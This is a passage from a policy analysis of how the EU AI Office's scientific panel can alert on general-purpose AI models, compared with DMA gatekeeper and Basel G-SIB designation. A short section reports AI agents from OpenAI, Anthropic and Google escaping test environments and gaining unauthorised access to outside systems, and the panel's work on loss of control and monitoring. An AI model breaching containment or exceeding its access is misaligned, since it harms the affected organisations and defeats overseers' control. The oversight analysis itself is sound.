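The whole process is slow compared with AI development. If the office takes two weeks to approve the request, the provider four weeks to answer, the panel two weeks to draft and vote, and the office another two weeks to decide on the alert, the process takes ten weeks. That assumes a rapporteur is already in place and no request has to be repeated. Only then would the Commission start to investigate. DeepSeek, the developer in the earlier example, built its R1 model on top of DeepSeek-V3 in less than ten weeks.

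### Which alerts can lead to designation

Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate a model under Annex XIII on its own initiative or after an alert "pursuant to Article 90(1), point (a)". Point (a) covers alerts about a concrete identifiable risk. Alerts that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 fall under point (b), which Article 52(4) doesn't mention. Read literally, Article 52(4) therefore doesn't provide for designation under Annex XIII after an alert that a model belongs in the stricter category.

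This may be a drafting mistake. Article 51 refers to designation after a qualified alert without limiting the grounds for the alert, and Recital 113 in the Act's preamble describes alerts as a way to tell the AI Office about models that may need classifying. But the difference may also have a reason. Without a Commission decision, a model can meet the conditions in Article 51 only by having high-impact capabilities, and its provider must then notify the Commission. If the provider does not, the Commission can designate the model under Article 52(1) without an alert. On this reading, an alert under point (b) identifies a model whose provider should have notified the Commission, and an alert under point (a) is for models that only a Commission decision can bring into the category.

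The second reading makes it hard for the panel to issue an alert about models that matter because of their reach. Röttger and colleagues were mainly concerned with gradual harms, such as a slight political bias repeated over millions of conversations. A widely used model with mediocre abilities doesn't meet the capability test, so the panel can't use point (b) and would have to call the bias a "concrete identifiable risk". It would struggle to justify that description for an effect that nobody can observe in any single conversation. It could do so if a study measured the bias across all the model's users, but such a study would need data that providers hold.

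The choice of point has limited practical effect because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative. If it received an alert under the wrong point, it could adopt the evidence as its own and proceed. A provider might argue in court that the Commission had used the wrong procedure, but the challenge would probably fail if the decision rested on the Annex XIII criteria and the Commission had heard the provider first. The panel can avoid the dispute by citing both points when the facts support them.

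The choice of ground may also affect an investigation. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate models with systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert under point (a). For a model that nobody has yet classified, the office would have to rely on its power to check a provider's compliance, or on the broader wording of Article 90, which lets it use its powers to assess the matter raised in the alert. Citing point (a) in the alert from the beginning would be safer.

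### Who appoints, pays and dismisses the experts

The Commission selects the panel's members, assigns them to tasks and appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation. The AI Office, which receives the panel's alerts, runs its secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure.

The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative can recover travel costs but receive no fee. Paying for every self-started project might encourage pointless ones, and paying only for alerts that pass would reward members for voting yes. A fairer rule would pay the drafters once 20 members had backed the work, the same number that the panel needs to request information.

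The Commission may dismiss experts who no longer meet the rules on independence and confidentiality, and Article 10 also lets the AI Office dismiss experts. Giving an unwelcome opinion is not a ground for dismissal. However, the office judges whether an expert is still independent, and the text sets no criteria for renewing the two-year term. An expert who wants to stay on after 2028 might reasonably wonder whether a troublesome alert would count against them.

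How much the risk of dismissal matters depends on what the experts have to lose. Most of them work in academia, according to the European Commission, and losing a seat that pays only for occasional tasks wouldn't hurt a professor much. Majority voting also offers some protection, since officials would find it hard to punish 31 people for the same decision. I expect the secretariat's control over appointments and timetables to constrain the panel more than fear of dismissal does.

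The rules on independence from companies are stricter. During their term, experts may not hold a job or contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models if it could affect their independence. They must also declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close family members. Past jobs and shareholdings do not automatically disqualify anyone, so a former employee of an AI company can join the panel, and readers must judge the declared interests for themselves.

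The rule is less clear for experts whose employers test models for AI companies, because it refers to the expert's own contracts, not the employer's. This may come up often, since people who have tested the most advanced models have often worked with the companies that make them. The Commission has published the members' biographies together with their declarations of interests, so outsiders can at least check for such ties.

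### The members

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 experts on 1 June 2026, much later than officials had planned to start using alerts. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex in July 2025 that the Commission would rely on the panel to monitor models from that August, during the year before its full enforcement powers arrived. Applications for the panel stayed open until mid-September, and the experts took office ten months into that year, so the panel could not issue alerts before then.

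The implementing regulation requires at least four-fifths of the panel's members to come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of those countries. According to the European Commission's published list, 49 of the 60 members come from these countries, one more than the minimum, and all 27 EU member states have at least one national on the panel. The other 11 include two each from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Members include Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, and Marius Hobbhahn, one of the researchers who proposed the capability test for high-impact models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës of Belgium is vice-chair.

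Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, argued in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the member states had forced national quotas on the Commission. He questioned whether small countries such as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced models. He wanted specialists with direct experience of testing models outside the big companies, and thought that earlier EU groups of AI generalists had produced mixed results.

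The members' listed expertise includes cyberattacks, measuring compute, evaluating capabilities and the security of AI companies, which suggests that the Commission found at least some of the specialists he wanted. But a quota can affect which subjects the members know without lowering anyone's qualifications. An alert about biological weapons needs the support of 31 people, most of whom will have spent their careers on other subjects.

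### What the panel has done so far

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 were the panel's first test. An OpenAI agent, a model that can take actions on its own, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in September Google disclosed a similar case involving its Gemini model.

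The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq, one group of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting on models escaping control, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI systems that help improve AI. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, opened the meeting.

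The panel then contributed questions to a second set of requests, which the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk reports that the office also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The panel had discussed that subject in October, so it may have written that question, but the Commission hasn't published which ones it wrote.

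These requests show that the panel can influence an investigation without an alert. Four weeks passed between the special meeting and the second set of requests. A formal alert would have required the AI Office to decide within two weeks, but the panel would first have needed to draft it and find 31 votes. The informal route was probably easier for everyone, but it depended entirely on the AI Office wanting the panel's help.

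The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. Members discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas: evaluations; cyber risk; manipulation and wider social risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. The AI Office also invited them to suggest topics for later work.

As of 25 November 2026, there was no public sign that the panel had issued a qualified alert. The Commission's accounts of the panel's meetings mention none, and a panel still working out its first projects is unlikely to have completed one. An alert could have gone unpublished, since the regulation doesn't expressly require anyone to publish it. The lack of published rules of procedure is clearer, because the regulation requires the secretariat to put them on a dedicated website. The Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, has the members' names and declarations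 but doesn't mention any rules. The Advisory Forum, a separate body for companies, academics and civil society groups that the Commission appointed on the same day as the panel, adopted its rules on 16 November.

The panel could legally vote on an alert without detailed rules, because the implementing regulation already sets the majority. But members would not know how long a vote stays open or whether those with a conflict of interest still count towards the 60.

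### What a majority of 60 experts would catch or miss

Because the panel has no known vote on an alert, there is no record from which to judge how well its majority rule works. A simple calculation shows how much depends on turnout. Suppose a model really is dangerous and each member who votes has the same chance of supporting an alert, independently of the others. The chance of reaching 31 votes is then:

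| Members who vote | Each supports the alert with 60% probability | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 93% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 45 | 14% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 35 | Under 0.1% | 1% | 73% |

If everyone votes, a panel whose members have even a modest ability to recognise danger gets the right answer most of the time, but if a quarter of them don't vote, the same experts miss about six dangerous models out of seven. The real panel would be less predictable than the table suggests, because members who rely on the same rapporteur's summary will tend to be right or wrong together.

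The rule is very good at preventing needless alerts. If each of the 60 members had a 30% chance of supporting an alert about a harmless model, the alert would pass less than once in a thousand votes. But a needless alert takes up some of the office's time and may lead to a request for documents, whereas a missed one could leave a dangerous model outside the stricter category. If missing a real danger is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm, the panel should issue an alert whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above one in eleven. A member who waits to be convinced that the model is dangerous applies a much higher standard than the law's "reason to suspect".

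Alerts about specialised risks are the hardest to pass. If the 60 members split evenly across the five areas of work, each area would have 12 experts. All 12 specialists in biological and chemical weapons could agree that a model was dangerous and still need 19 votes from members who know less about the subject and may not be allowed to see the evidence. An alert about a well-known model that had failed in public would be much easier to pass, but the AI Office would probably already know about the failure.

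The panel also can't warn about what its members don't know. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told journalists the Commission had learned of some of the summer's incidents from the press, and that the companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. Part-time experts without access to company systems are unlikely to do better. They are better placed to notice what companies have no duty to report, such as a cheap open-weight model that performs unexpectedly well in a university's tests.

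Lawyers and the Commission also disagree about whether the law covers models that a company has not yet released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and The Next Web reports that lawyers think this exempts testing. But Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express. Article 90 refers only to general-purpose models, so a provider could argue that the panel cannot issue an alert about a model still in testing.

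The panel's own rules of procedure could solve much of the turnout problem. The implementing regulation requires them to cover votes by silence procedure, in which a proposal usually passes unless members object by a deadline. If 25 of the 60 members never reply and their silence counts against an alert, 31 of the remaining 35 must support it. If their silence counts as consent, six are enough. It is unclear whether silent members can count towards the majority that the regulation requires for an alert, and six active supporters would be a weak basis for a warning. A sensible compromise would be to count silence as consent only once a minimum number of members, perhaps 20, have voted in favour. The panel can't adopt this alone, because the rules need the agreement of the secretariat, which the AI Office helps to run.

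## How the Commission has used judgment under the Digital Markets Act

Since 2023 the Commission has used a power over online platforms that is very similar to the one it holds over AI models. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach their customers. As with AI models, a company that meets numeric thresholds is presumed to qualify, but the Commission can decide that it does not, or designate a company that falls below them.

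### The thresholds and the route below them

A gatekeeper has to meet three requirements, and the DMA presumes that it meets each of them at certain figures:

| Requirement | Presumed when |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU's internal market | The company has EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the same service in at least three member states |
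| Its service is an important gateway between businesses and end users | The service has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | The service reached both user figures in each of the last three financial years |

The service must be one of the ten kinds the DMA lists, such as search engines, operating systems and cloud computing. A company that meets all the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The AI Act's Annex XIII also uses the figure of 10,000 business users, but the DMA counts only businesses that were active on the service during the year and also requires 45 million end users.

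Article 3(8) of the DMA covers companies that miss at least one threshold but still meet all three requirements. The Commission looks at the company's size, the number of users, network effects and data advantages, economies of scale and scope, how hard it is for users to switch, and whether the company can use its other businesses to support the service. The last item, "other structural business or service characteristics", leaves the list open. The Commission need only consider "some or all" of these elements, whereas it must consider all seven criteria in Annex XIII. Neither law assigns weights to the criteria.

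Under the DMA, the Commission "shall" designate a company that meets the requirements, while Article 52 of the AI Act only permits it to designate a model. But the Commission also has some discretion under the DMA, which narrows the difference, because it must carry out a market investigation first and Article 17 lets it decide whether to open one.

The investigation begins with a decision that describes the issue. The Commission then aims to send the company preliminary findings within six months and to finish within twelve, after consulting a committee of national representatives. It only has to "endeavour" to meet these dates, so missing them has no legal consequence. Article 52 doesn't set even non-binding targets.

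The DMA also covers some situations that Article 52 leaves open. If a company below the thresholds persistently obstructs an investigation, the Commission may designate it on the available facts. If a company's position is not yet entrenched but soon will be, the Commission can impose only a few of the duties. It must review every designation at least every three years, and it can repeal one at any time if the original information was wrong.

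### iPadOS: one figure short

In July 2023 Apple notified the Commission of four services that met the thresholds and added that iPadOS, its tablet operating system, was a core platform service that did not, according to the European Commission's *Case DMA.100047* (2023). The Commission had first planned to list iPadOS together with iOS, the iPhone's operating system, according to the European Commission's *Cases DMA.100013 Apple* (2023). Together, the two would have easily met the thresholds. The Commission then accepted that they were separate services, which meant iPadOS did not meet the thresholds, and opened a market investigation on 5 September 2023.

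iPadOS had too few end users to meet the threshold. The public version of the opening decision gives the monthly average for 2021 only as "less than 45" million. Eunews reports that the number was close to the threshold, and that iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users, which would be about 110,000.

The Commission gave six reasons for investigating: Apple's market value, the user numbers, network effects, the low cost of adding users, the difficulty of leaving Apple's products, and Apple's ability to subsidise one business from another. Only the user numbers were about the iPad in particular, and most of the reasons describe Apple as a whole and would apply about as well to its watch software.

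The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2024), the Polish text of the official summary of the final decision, explains that businesses valued iPadOS as a way to reach customers who are willing to pay. iPadOS had been one of the two leading tablet systems in the EU for more than ten years, and the Commission expected its already large user numbers to keep growing. The deciding evidence was therefore mostly numerical too. The Commission let a very large margin over one threshold, a long history and a growth forecast make up for a small shortfall on another threshold. This was a fairly modest use of judgment, and Apple could have predicted it.

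On 29 April 2024 the Commission added iPadOS to Apple's list, which Pinsent Masons' *European Commission makes first ‘qualitative’ designation under Digital Markets Act* describes as the first designation on qualitative criteria. The investigation took 237 days:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Opening to preliminary findings | 5 September to 13 December 2023 | 99 |
| Apple sees the file and replies | 13 December 2023 to 17 January 2024 | 35 |
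| Reply to final decision | 17 January to 29 April 2024 | 103 |

Apple's right to be heard accounted for about 15% of the time, and the Commission spent the rest gathering evidence, consulting and writing. Apple then had six months to comply with its obligations, which included letting users install alternative app stores and choose their default browser, according to the European Commission's *Apple’s operating system iPadOS must comply with all relevant obligations* (2024). The obligations therefore took effect almost fourteen months after the investigation began.

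### Services that met the thresholds and stayed out

On the day it opened the iPadOS case, the Commission also opened investigations into four services above the thresholds: Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising. Both companies had argued that their services were not important gateways. The Commission can investigate such arguments if they "manifestly call into question" the presumption that services above the thresholds are important gateways, and it then aims to decide within five months. It decided all four cases on 12 February 2024, a week after that target, and Pinsent Masons' *European Commission closes four Digital Markets Act investigations* reports that none of the services became subject to the rules.

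Bloomberg's *Apple iMessage, Microsoft Bing Dodge EU’s Big Tech Crackdown* (2024) reports that the Commission exempted the two services because they were not dominant enough. The Commission later exempted the social network X on similar grounds. Agence Europe's *EU finally decides not to designate X as ‘gatekeeper’ under DMA* reports that X notified the Commission in March 2024, arguing that it was not an important gateway, and that the investigation ran from May to October.

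The Commission's reasoning is clearest in its February 2026 decision not to designate Apple Ads and Apple Maps. According to the European Commission's *Commission finds Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated* (2026), Apple Maps has a fairly low usage rate in the EU, and Apple Ads has very limited scale in online advertising. The thresholds are absolute, but the Commission judged importance relative to the rest of the market, where a service with 45 million users can still be small next to its largest rival. A fixed compute threshold for AI models likewise doesn't measure a model's importance relative to its rivals.

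The Commission granted some exemptions much more quickly. Wolters Kluwer's *A Game of Hide and Seek* notes that it accepted the arguments for Gmail and Outlook.com in the first round, and calls the practice irregular. Article 3(5) provides for rejecting a company's arguments or investigating them, but doesn't mention accepting them outright. Accepting a plainly good argument at once saves time, but outsiders learn less about why the Commission exempted a large company.

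### Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure

The cloud cases are a harder test of judgment. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, which rent out computing power and storage. Cloud computing had been on the DMA's list of covered services from the start, but the Commission left the sector alone for more than two years after its first designations.

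In June 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that AWS and Azure should both be on the list. The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that they were the largest and second-largest cloud providers in the EU but had missed the criteria for users and revenue. The report is probably wrong about revenue, because the DMA counts the turnover or market value of the whole group, and Amazon and Microsoft are far above both figures. The likelier problem is the threshold of 45 million monthly end users, which is an odd measure for a service whose customers are mainly businesses. Millions of people may depend on an app that runs on AWS without being AWS users themselves.

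iPadOS narrowly missed the numeric threshold, but for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses the threshold measures the wrong thing, so the Commission has to rely more on market structure. IT之家's *路透社：亚马逊 / 微软最赚钱的云业务在欧洲恐将列入“守门人”，面临最严监管*, a Chinese account of a Reuters report, lists the main grounds for designation as a huge customer base, high switching costs and lock-in.

This makes it harder to say where the category ends. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech* gives global market shares for early 2026 of 28% for AWS, 21% for Azure and 14% for Google Cloud. Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring Google's growing power. The seven-point gap may well be a good reason to treat Microsoft and Google differently, but Microsoft could not have learned from any published rule that the line would fall there. Amazon objects that competition in Europe is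 healthy and that the EU's regulations overlap.

The Commission sent its preliminary findings about seven months after opening the cases, missing its six-month target, and has since missed the twelve-month target too. The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* reported that officials planned to issue the decision in November 2026, though the timing could slip. As of early December, the Commission had finished investigating and still planned to designate both services but had not announced a final decision. Each company would have six months to comply after designation, so the duties will probably not apply before mid-2027.

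### More exemptions than additions

| Case | Met the thresholds? | Length of investigation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| iMessage, Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | Yes | Just over 5 months | Exempt |
| X | Yes | About 5 months | Exempt |
| iPadOS | No | Nearly 8 months | Designated |
| AWS, Azure | No | Over 12 months | Designation expected |

The Commission has exempted at least nine services that met the thresholds, including Gmail, Outlook.com, Apple Ads and Apple Maps. It has designated one service that did not meet them, and will probably soon designate two more.

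A company above the thresholds must notify the Commission, and it has a strong incentive to send a well-prepared case for exemption with its figures. No company asks to be added, so the Commission has to find those cases itself. In the only such case it has completed, Apple had already supplied the numbers. The Commission's record therefore doesn't show that the thresholds produce more wrongful designations than missed ones.

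All three services below the thresholds belong to companies that were already gatekeepers for other services. The Commission has not yet used Article 3(8) to designate a company that was not already a gatekeeper. The Apple investigation took almost eight months, even though the Commission already knew Apple's business, had its notification on file and could reuse findings from the other Apple decisions.

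The courts have so far said little about how much freedom the Commission has below the thresholds. Wolters Kluwer's *The General Court Rejects Apple’s Appeal on its Designation Decision* reports that the EU's General Court found two of Apple's grounds of appeal inadmissible, but that dispute was about iOS and iMessage. Companies now have a body of decisions to compare their case with, whereas AI developers have nothing similar for Annex XIII. *The rhyme and reason of gatekeeper designation under the Digital Markets Act* (Bostoen and Monti, 2025) analysed the first 34 decisions and concluded that the Commission's practice and the first court judgment had added substance to the text of the law.

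### What carries over to AI models

The main obstacle to designating AI models by judgment is the time it takes. If the Commission had opened a case on DeepSeek-V3 at its release in December 2024 and worked as fast as it did on iPadOS, it would have decided in August 2025, when the model had probably already fallen behind newer ones. At the speed of the cloud cases, it would have decided in 2026.

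If a model stays close to the frontier for a year, an investigation as long as the one into X would leave about seven months in which the extra duties matter. One as long as the iPadOS case would leave four, and one as long as the cloud cases would leave none. If the cut-off were revised every six months, as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, a model could be above it when the Commission opened its case and below it when the Commission was ready to decide.

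The DMA's slow process is workable because the law deals with lasting market positions. The Commission could cite more than ten years of iPadOS as a leading tablet system, and the eight months it took to decide made little difference to that position. Under the DMA, the Commission also designates a company for a service, so its decision covers each new version of iPadOS. The AI Act classifies models, so the Commission would need a new decision for each model a developer trains from scratch.

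The DMA's methods suit designating models by reach better than by benchmark rank, because reach changes more slowly. A business that has built its software around one model may stay with it for years. The Commission has also learned to handle evidence on user counts, switching costs and lock-in. But the DMA has an annex on how to count active users and requires companies above its thresholds to report the result, while Annex XIII of the AI Act contains neither a counting method nor a reporting duty.

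The iPadOS timetable suggests that the Commission could move much faster and still give the company as much time to reply. Apple took five weeks to reply. If the AI Office already had test results, and a published capability test to compare them with, it might need two weeks to write preliminary findings and two more to decide after the reply, for a total of nine weeks. That is optimistic for a first case, especially if the company disputes the tests, but even twice that would be about half the time the iPadOS case took.

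Much of the DMA procedure could be used unchanged to designate AI models. The Commission published its reasons for investigating iPadOS before it reached a conclusion, and the summary of its final decision gives the date of every step, so anyone can see how long each stage took. The power to designate on available facts would also be useful when a developer outside Europe doesn't respond to the Commission.

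Finding AI models to designate would still be harder than finding cases under the DMA. Apple told the Commission about iPadOS, and the Commission didn't need an investigation to learn that Amazon and Microsoft run large cloud services. The DMA cases therefore offer little guidance on spotting an unfamiliar developer, so that job falls mainly to the scientific panel.

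## Supervisory judgment in the scoring of global banks

The Digital Markets Act does not weight the elements the Commission considers, so a company cannot know how large a surplus on one figure makes up for a shortfall on another. Supervisors of the world's largest banks use a weighted formula and have written rules on when they may depart from its result.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and supervisors agree on minimum standards for international banks, created the formula for scoring global banks. It estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world economy. A bank that scores above the cut-off is a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) and must finance more of its business with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up in 2009 in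 response to the financial crisis, publishes the list of G-SIBs every November.

### How the score works

According to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2021), supervisors collect 13 indicators from a sample of banks, mainly the 75 largest. National supervisors may add other banks to the sample, so they use judgment before anyone calculates a score.

For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for the whole sample and multiply by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures (roughly, its assets and commitments) therefore scores 300 basis points for size. The indicators fall into five categories, each worth 20% of the final score:

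| Category | Indicators, with their weight in the final score |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country (10% each) |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to other financial firms, borrowing from them, securities issued (6.67% each) |
| Substitutability (how hard the bank would be to replace) | Assets held in custody, payments (6.67% each); underwriting, trading volume (3.33% each) |
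| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets without a market price, securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) |

The final score is the average of the five category scores, rounded to the nearest whole point, but substitutability can contribute no more than 500 points to that average:

Score = (size + cross-border activity + interconnectedness + min(substitutability, 500) + complexity) / 5

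The Basel Committee added this cap on the substitutability score in 2013, after it found that the category had more influence than intended at banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody. An older version of *Global systemically important banks* describes a bank that holds 20% of the sample's custody assets. Its substitutability score would be 837, but the cap reduces this to 500, which gives a final score of 283. Without the cap, the final score would be 350, enough for a higher capital requirement. The cap also reflects official judgment, but it is part of the formula, so it applies to every bank and anyone can calculate its effect.

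G-SIBs fall into "buckets" of 100 points, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. Each bucket requires extra capital, measured as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets (its assets, with riskier ones counting for more). Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest list, gives the banks in each bucket:

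| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks on the November 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 banks |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 banks |

Regulators try to keep the top bucket empty to deter further growth. These percentages are minimums, and the Federal Reserve sets its own requirements for American banks.

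The cut-off has stayed at 130 since the Committee set it using end-2012 data, but the sample totals change every year. A bank with exposures of €1 trillion would have scored 151 for size on end-2013 data and only 89 on end-2024 data, because the sample grew by about 70%. A bank therefore keeps its score only if it grows as fast as its peers. The AI Act's compute threshold has no such adjustment, so it covers more models each year. The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest American banks, similarly objects in *The unlevel playing field gets even steeper* that US scores rise as the economy grows, which the Basel version avoids.

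A weakness of relative scores is that none of them would change if all the large banks became more dangerous at the same pace.

### A bank ten points short

Suppose a bank scores 150 for size, 100 for cross-border activity, 120 for interconnectedness, 90 for substitutability and 140 for complexity. Its average is 120, ten points below the cut-off.

The bank would have to change a great deal to close this apparently small gap by itself. Because scores are rounded, it needs 129.5, which would take 47.5 more category points. On end-2024 data, a size score of 150 corresponds to exposures of about €1.7 trillion. To reach the cut-off through size alone, the bank would have to add roughly €540 billion, or about a third. To reach it through payments, which have a smaller weight, it would have to process about €50 trillion more a year.

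Supervisors can also put the bank on the list at its present size if they can show that its failure would do more damage than its score on the 13 indicators implies. The easiest case is a recent merger. Most banks report figures as of 31 December, so if the bank bought a rival in February, its score does not include the rival. Scores are shares of the same totals, so supervisors can add the two scores, adjusting for any business the banks did with each other. A rival with a score of 25 would bring the total to about 145. The Committee gives a major restructuring as an example of information that an indicator may not capture.

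A harder case is a bank that handles most of the payments in one regional currency. Its share of world payments may be small, yet no other bank could quickly take over the work. For cases like this, the Basel Committee collects ancillary indicators, extra figures that do not count towards the score. Its *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* cover them in a separate section. A supervisor would still have to argue that trouble in one currency would spread to the rest of the world, since the list is meant for banks whose failure would cause global damage.

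If the override succeeded, the bank would enter the lowest bucket. With risk-weighted assets of €600 billion, it would need €6 billion of extra capital. It would also have to issue debt that can absorb losses in a crisis, help plan for its own orderly failure, and meet higher risk management standards.

### The limits on judgment

The Basel Committee reserves overrides for exceptional cases and expects them to be rare. Supervisors must support a proposed override with well-documented, verifiable information, whether their argument is qualitative or quantitative. They may challenge a score only if the change would materially affect the bank's treatment, so they could not propose raising the example bank's score from 120 to 125.

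Proposals must also concern the damage a failure would cause, not how likely the bank is to fail. A supervisor who thinks the example bank has made reckless loans cannot use that as a reason to list it. Supervisors also may not take account of how well a country's laws deal with failing banks. During the 2011 consultation, many respondents asked for a lower requirement where a bank had a credible plan for winding itself up. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2011) records that the Committee discussed the idea at length and rejected it, because the failure of a G-SIB would still put the world economy at disproportionate risk.

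Supervisors collect the data and comment on them, and the Committee then applies the formula mechanically. National authorities propose adjustments only after that, so everyone involved knows the bank's original score and can see how far a proposal departs from it. The Committee makes recommendations, and the FSB and national authorities take the final decisions in consultation with it.

How much proof a supervisor needs depends on whose bank it is:

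| Who makes the proposal | To lower the bank's requirement | To raise it |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's home supervisor | Stronger justification | Ordinary justification |
| Another country's authority | Ordinary justification | Stronger justification |

An authority other than the home supervisor must also take into account the views of the home supervisor and of the main countries where the bank operates. The Committee explains the difference by saying that it sets minimum standards. This explains the first row well, since a supervisor may always ask more of its own banks but should not easily be able to ask less. It explains the second row less well, where the more likely reason is that a foreign authority knows less about the bank and may want to burden a competitor of its own banks.

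These rules limit national favouritism, but they can't make anyone propose an upward override. A home supervisor can usually require its bank to hold more capital under national law without persuading an international committee, but it needs the committee's agreement to lower the international requirement. One would therefore expect more serious efforts to move banks down than up.

### Two banks added in 2011

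The FSB's first list, in November 2011, had 29 banks. According to the rules that the Committee published that month, 27 of them qualified on their scores, and home supervisors had added the other two by judgment. The Committee did not name the two banks.

Outsiders could not work out who they were either. During the consultation, many banks had criticised the method as opaque. The Basel Committee promised to publish the cut-off and the sample totals, but only by November 2014. Even the original sample of 73 banks had depended partly on supervisors' judgment.

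A year later the list had 28 banks. The Financial Stability Board (2012) added BBVA and Standard Chartered, and removed Commerzbank and Lloyds because they had become less important to the global financial system. It also removed Dexia, which was already being wound up. This explanation does not show whether the two banks added by judgment stayed on the list.

Judgment came up again in 2016, when four banks moved to a higher bucket and three to a lower one. The FSB attributed the changes to better data, changes in the banks' activity and supervisory judgment (statement reproduced in Digital Finance Analytics, 2016). It did not say which causes applied to which bank, so supervisors may have overridden the scores of several banks, up or down, or judgment may have decided only one move.

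### The 2022 discount for euro-area banks

The largest use of judgment began with a 2011 request from some European respondents that the Committee treat the European Union as a single market, which would have lowered the cross-border scores of European banks. The Committee turned the request down but agreed to return to the question as Europe made progress on common supervision, a common system for failing banks and sharing the costs of failure.

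Europe then built most of a banking union, in which one supervisor and one resolution system cover mainly the countries that use the euro. The European Union also gave its own rules a second score for these banks, which leaves out their cross-border business within the union. In May 2022 the Basel Committee followed part of the way. As the Basel Committee (2022) announced, it would calculate a parallel score for G-SIBs based in the banking union and use it to decide their buckets. The parallel score includes 66% of the reduction that would come from treating exposures within the union as domestic:

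Adjusted score = ordinary score − 0.66 × (ordinary score − score with union exposures counted as domestic)

For example, a bank might have an ordinary score of 350 and a cross-border score of 600, half of which comes from other countries in the union. Treating that half as domestic would lower the cross-border score by 300 and the final score by 60. The bank gets 66% of that reduction, about 40 points, so its adjusted score is 310. This moves it from bucket 3 to bucket 2 and cuts its requirement from 2% to 1.5%. With risk-weighted assets of €800 billion, it would need €4 billion less capital.

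This mattered most to BNP Paribas. It had the highest surcharge of the banking union's G-SIBs, according to the Gulf Times' *European banks led by BNP to benefit from Basel rule change*. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) moved it up to the 2% bucket in November 2021 and back to 1.5% a year later, when the parallel score was in use. The FSB's *2022 list of global systemically important banks* acknowledged that the Committee had used supervisory judgment to deal with the banking union.

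The decision is hard to reconcile with the Committee's own limits. Overrides are supposed to be exceptional, but this one applies every year to all seven of the banking union's G-SIBs, almost a quarter of the list. Supervisors are also supposed to ignore the quality of the system for dealing with failing banks, but the European Union had introduced the second score to reflect its ability to wind up cross-border groups in an orderly way.

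The discount has a reasonable defence. The cross-border category exists partly because a failure is harder to manage when many national authorities have to coordinate. Where a single authority has taken over much of that work, an exposure in another member country may do less damage in a failure. In 2011 the Committee had also set out what it wanted to see before reconsidering, and much of that had since happened. The discount changed no bank's place on the list and did not affect other banks' scores.

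The Financial Services Forum objects that a banking union is not a federal state with one bankruptcy code. It complains that the Committee announced the change in a press release without inviting comments on a specific proposal. The same release described new rules on climate risk and crypto-assets that had gone through consultation. The Forum's members compete with BNP Paribas and want lower requirements, but the complaint about procedure is fair. The Committee gave no reason for choosing 66% instead of half or all of the reduction. The Forum concedes that the Federal Reserve must have taken part in the decision, since it is a member of the Committee, which decides by consensus.

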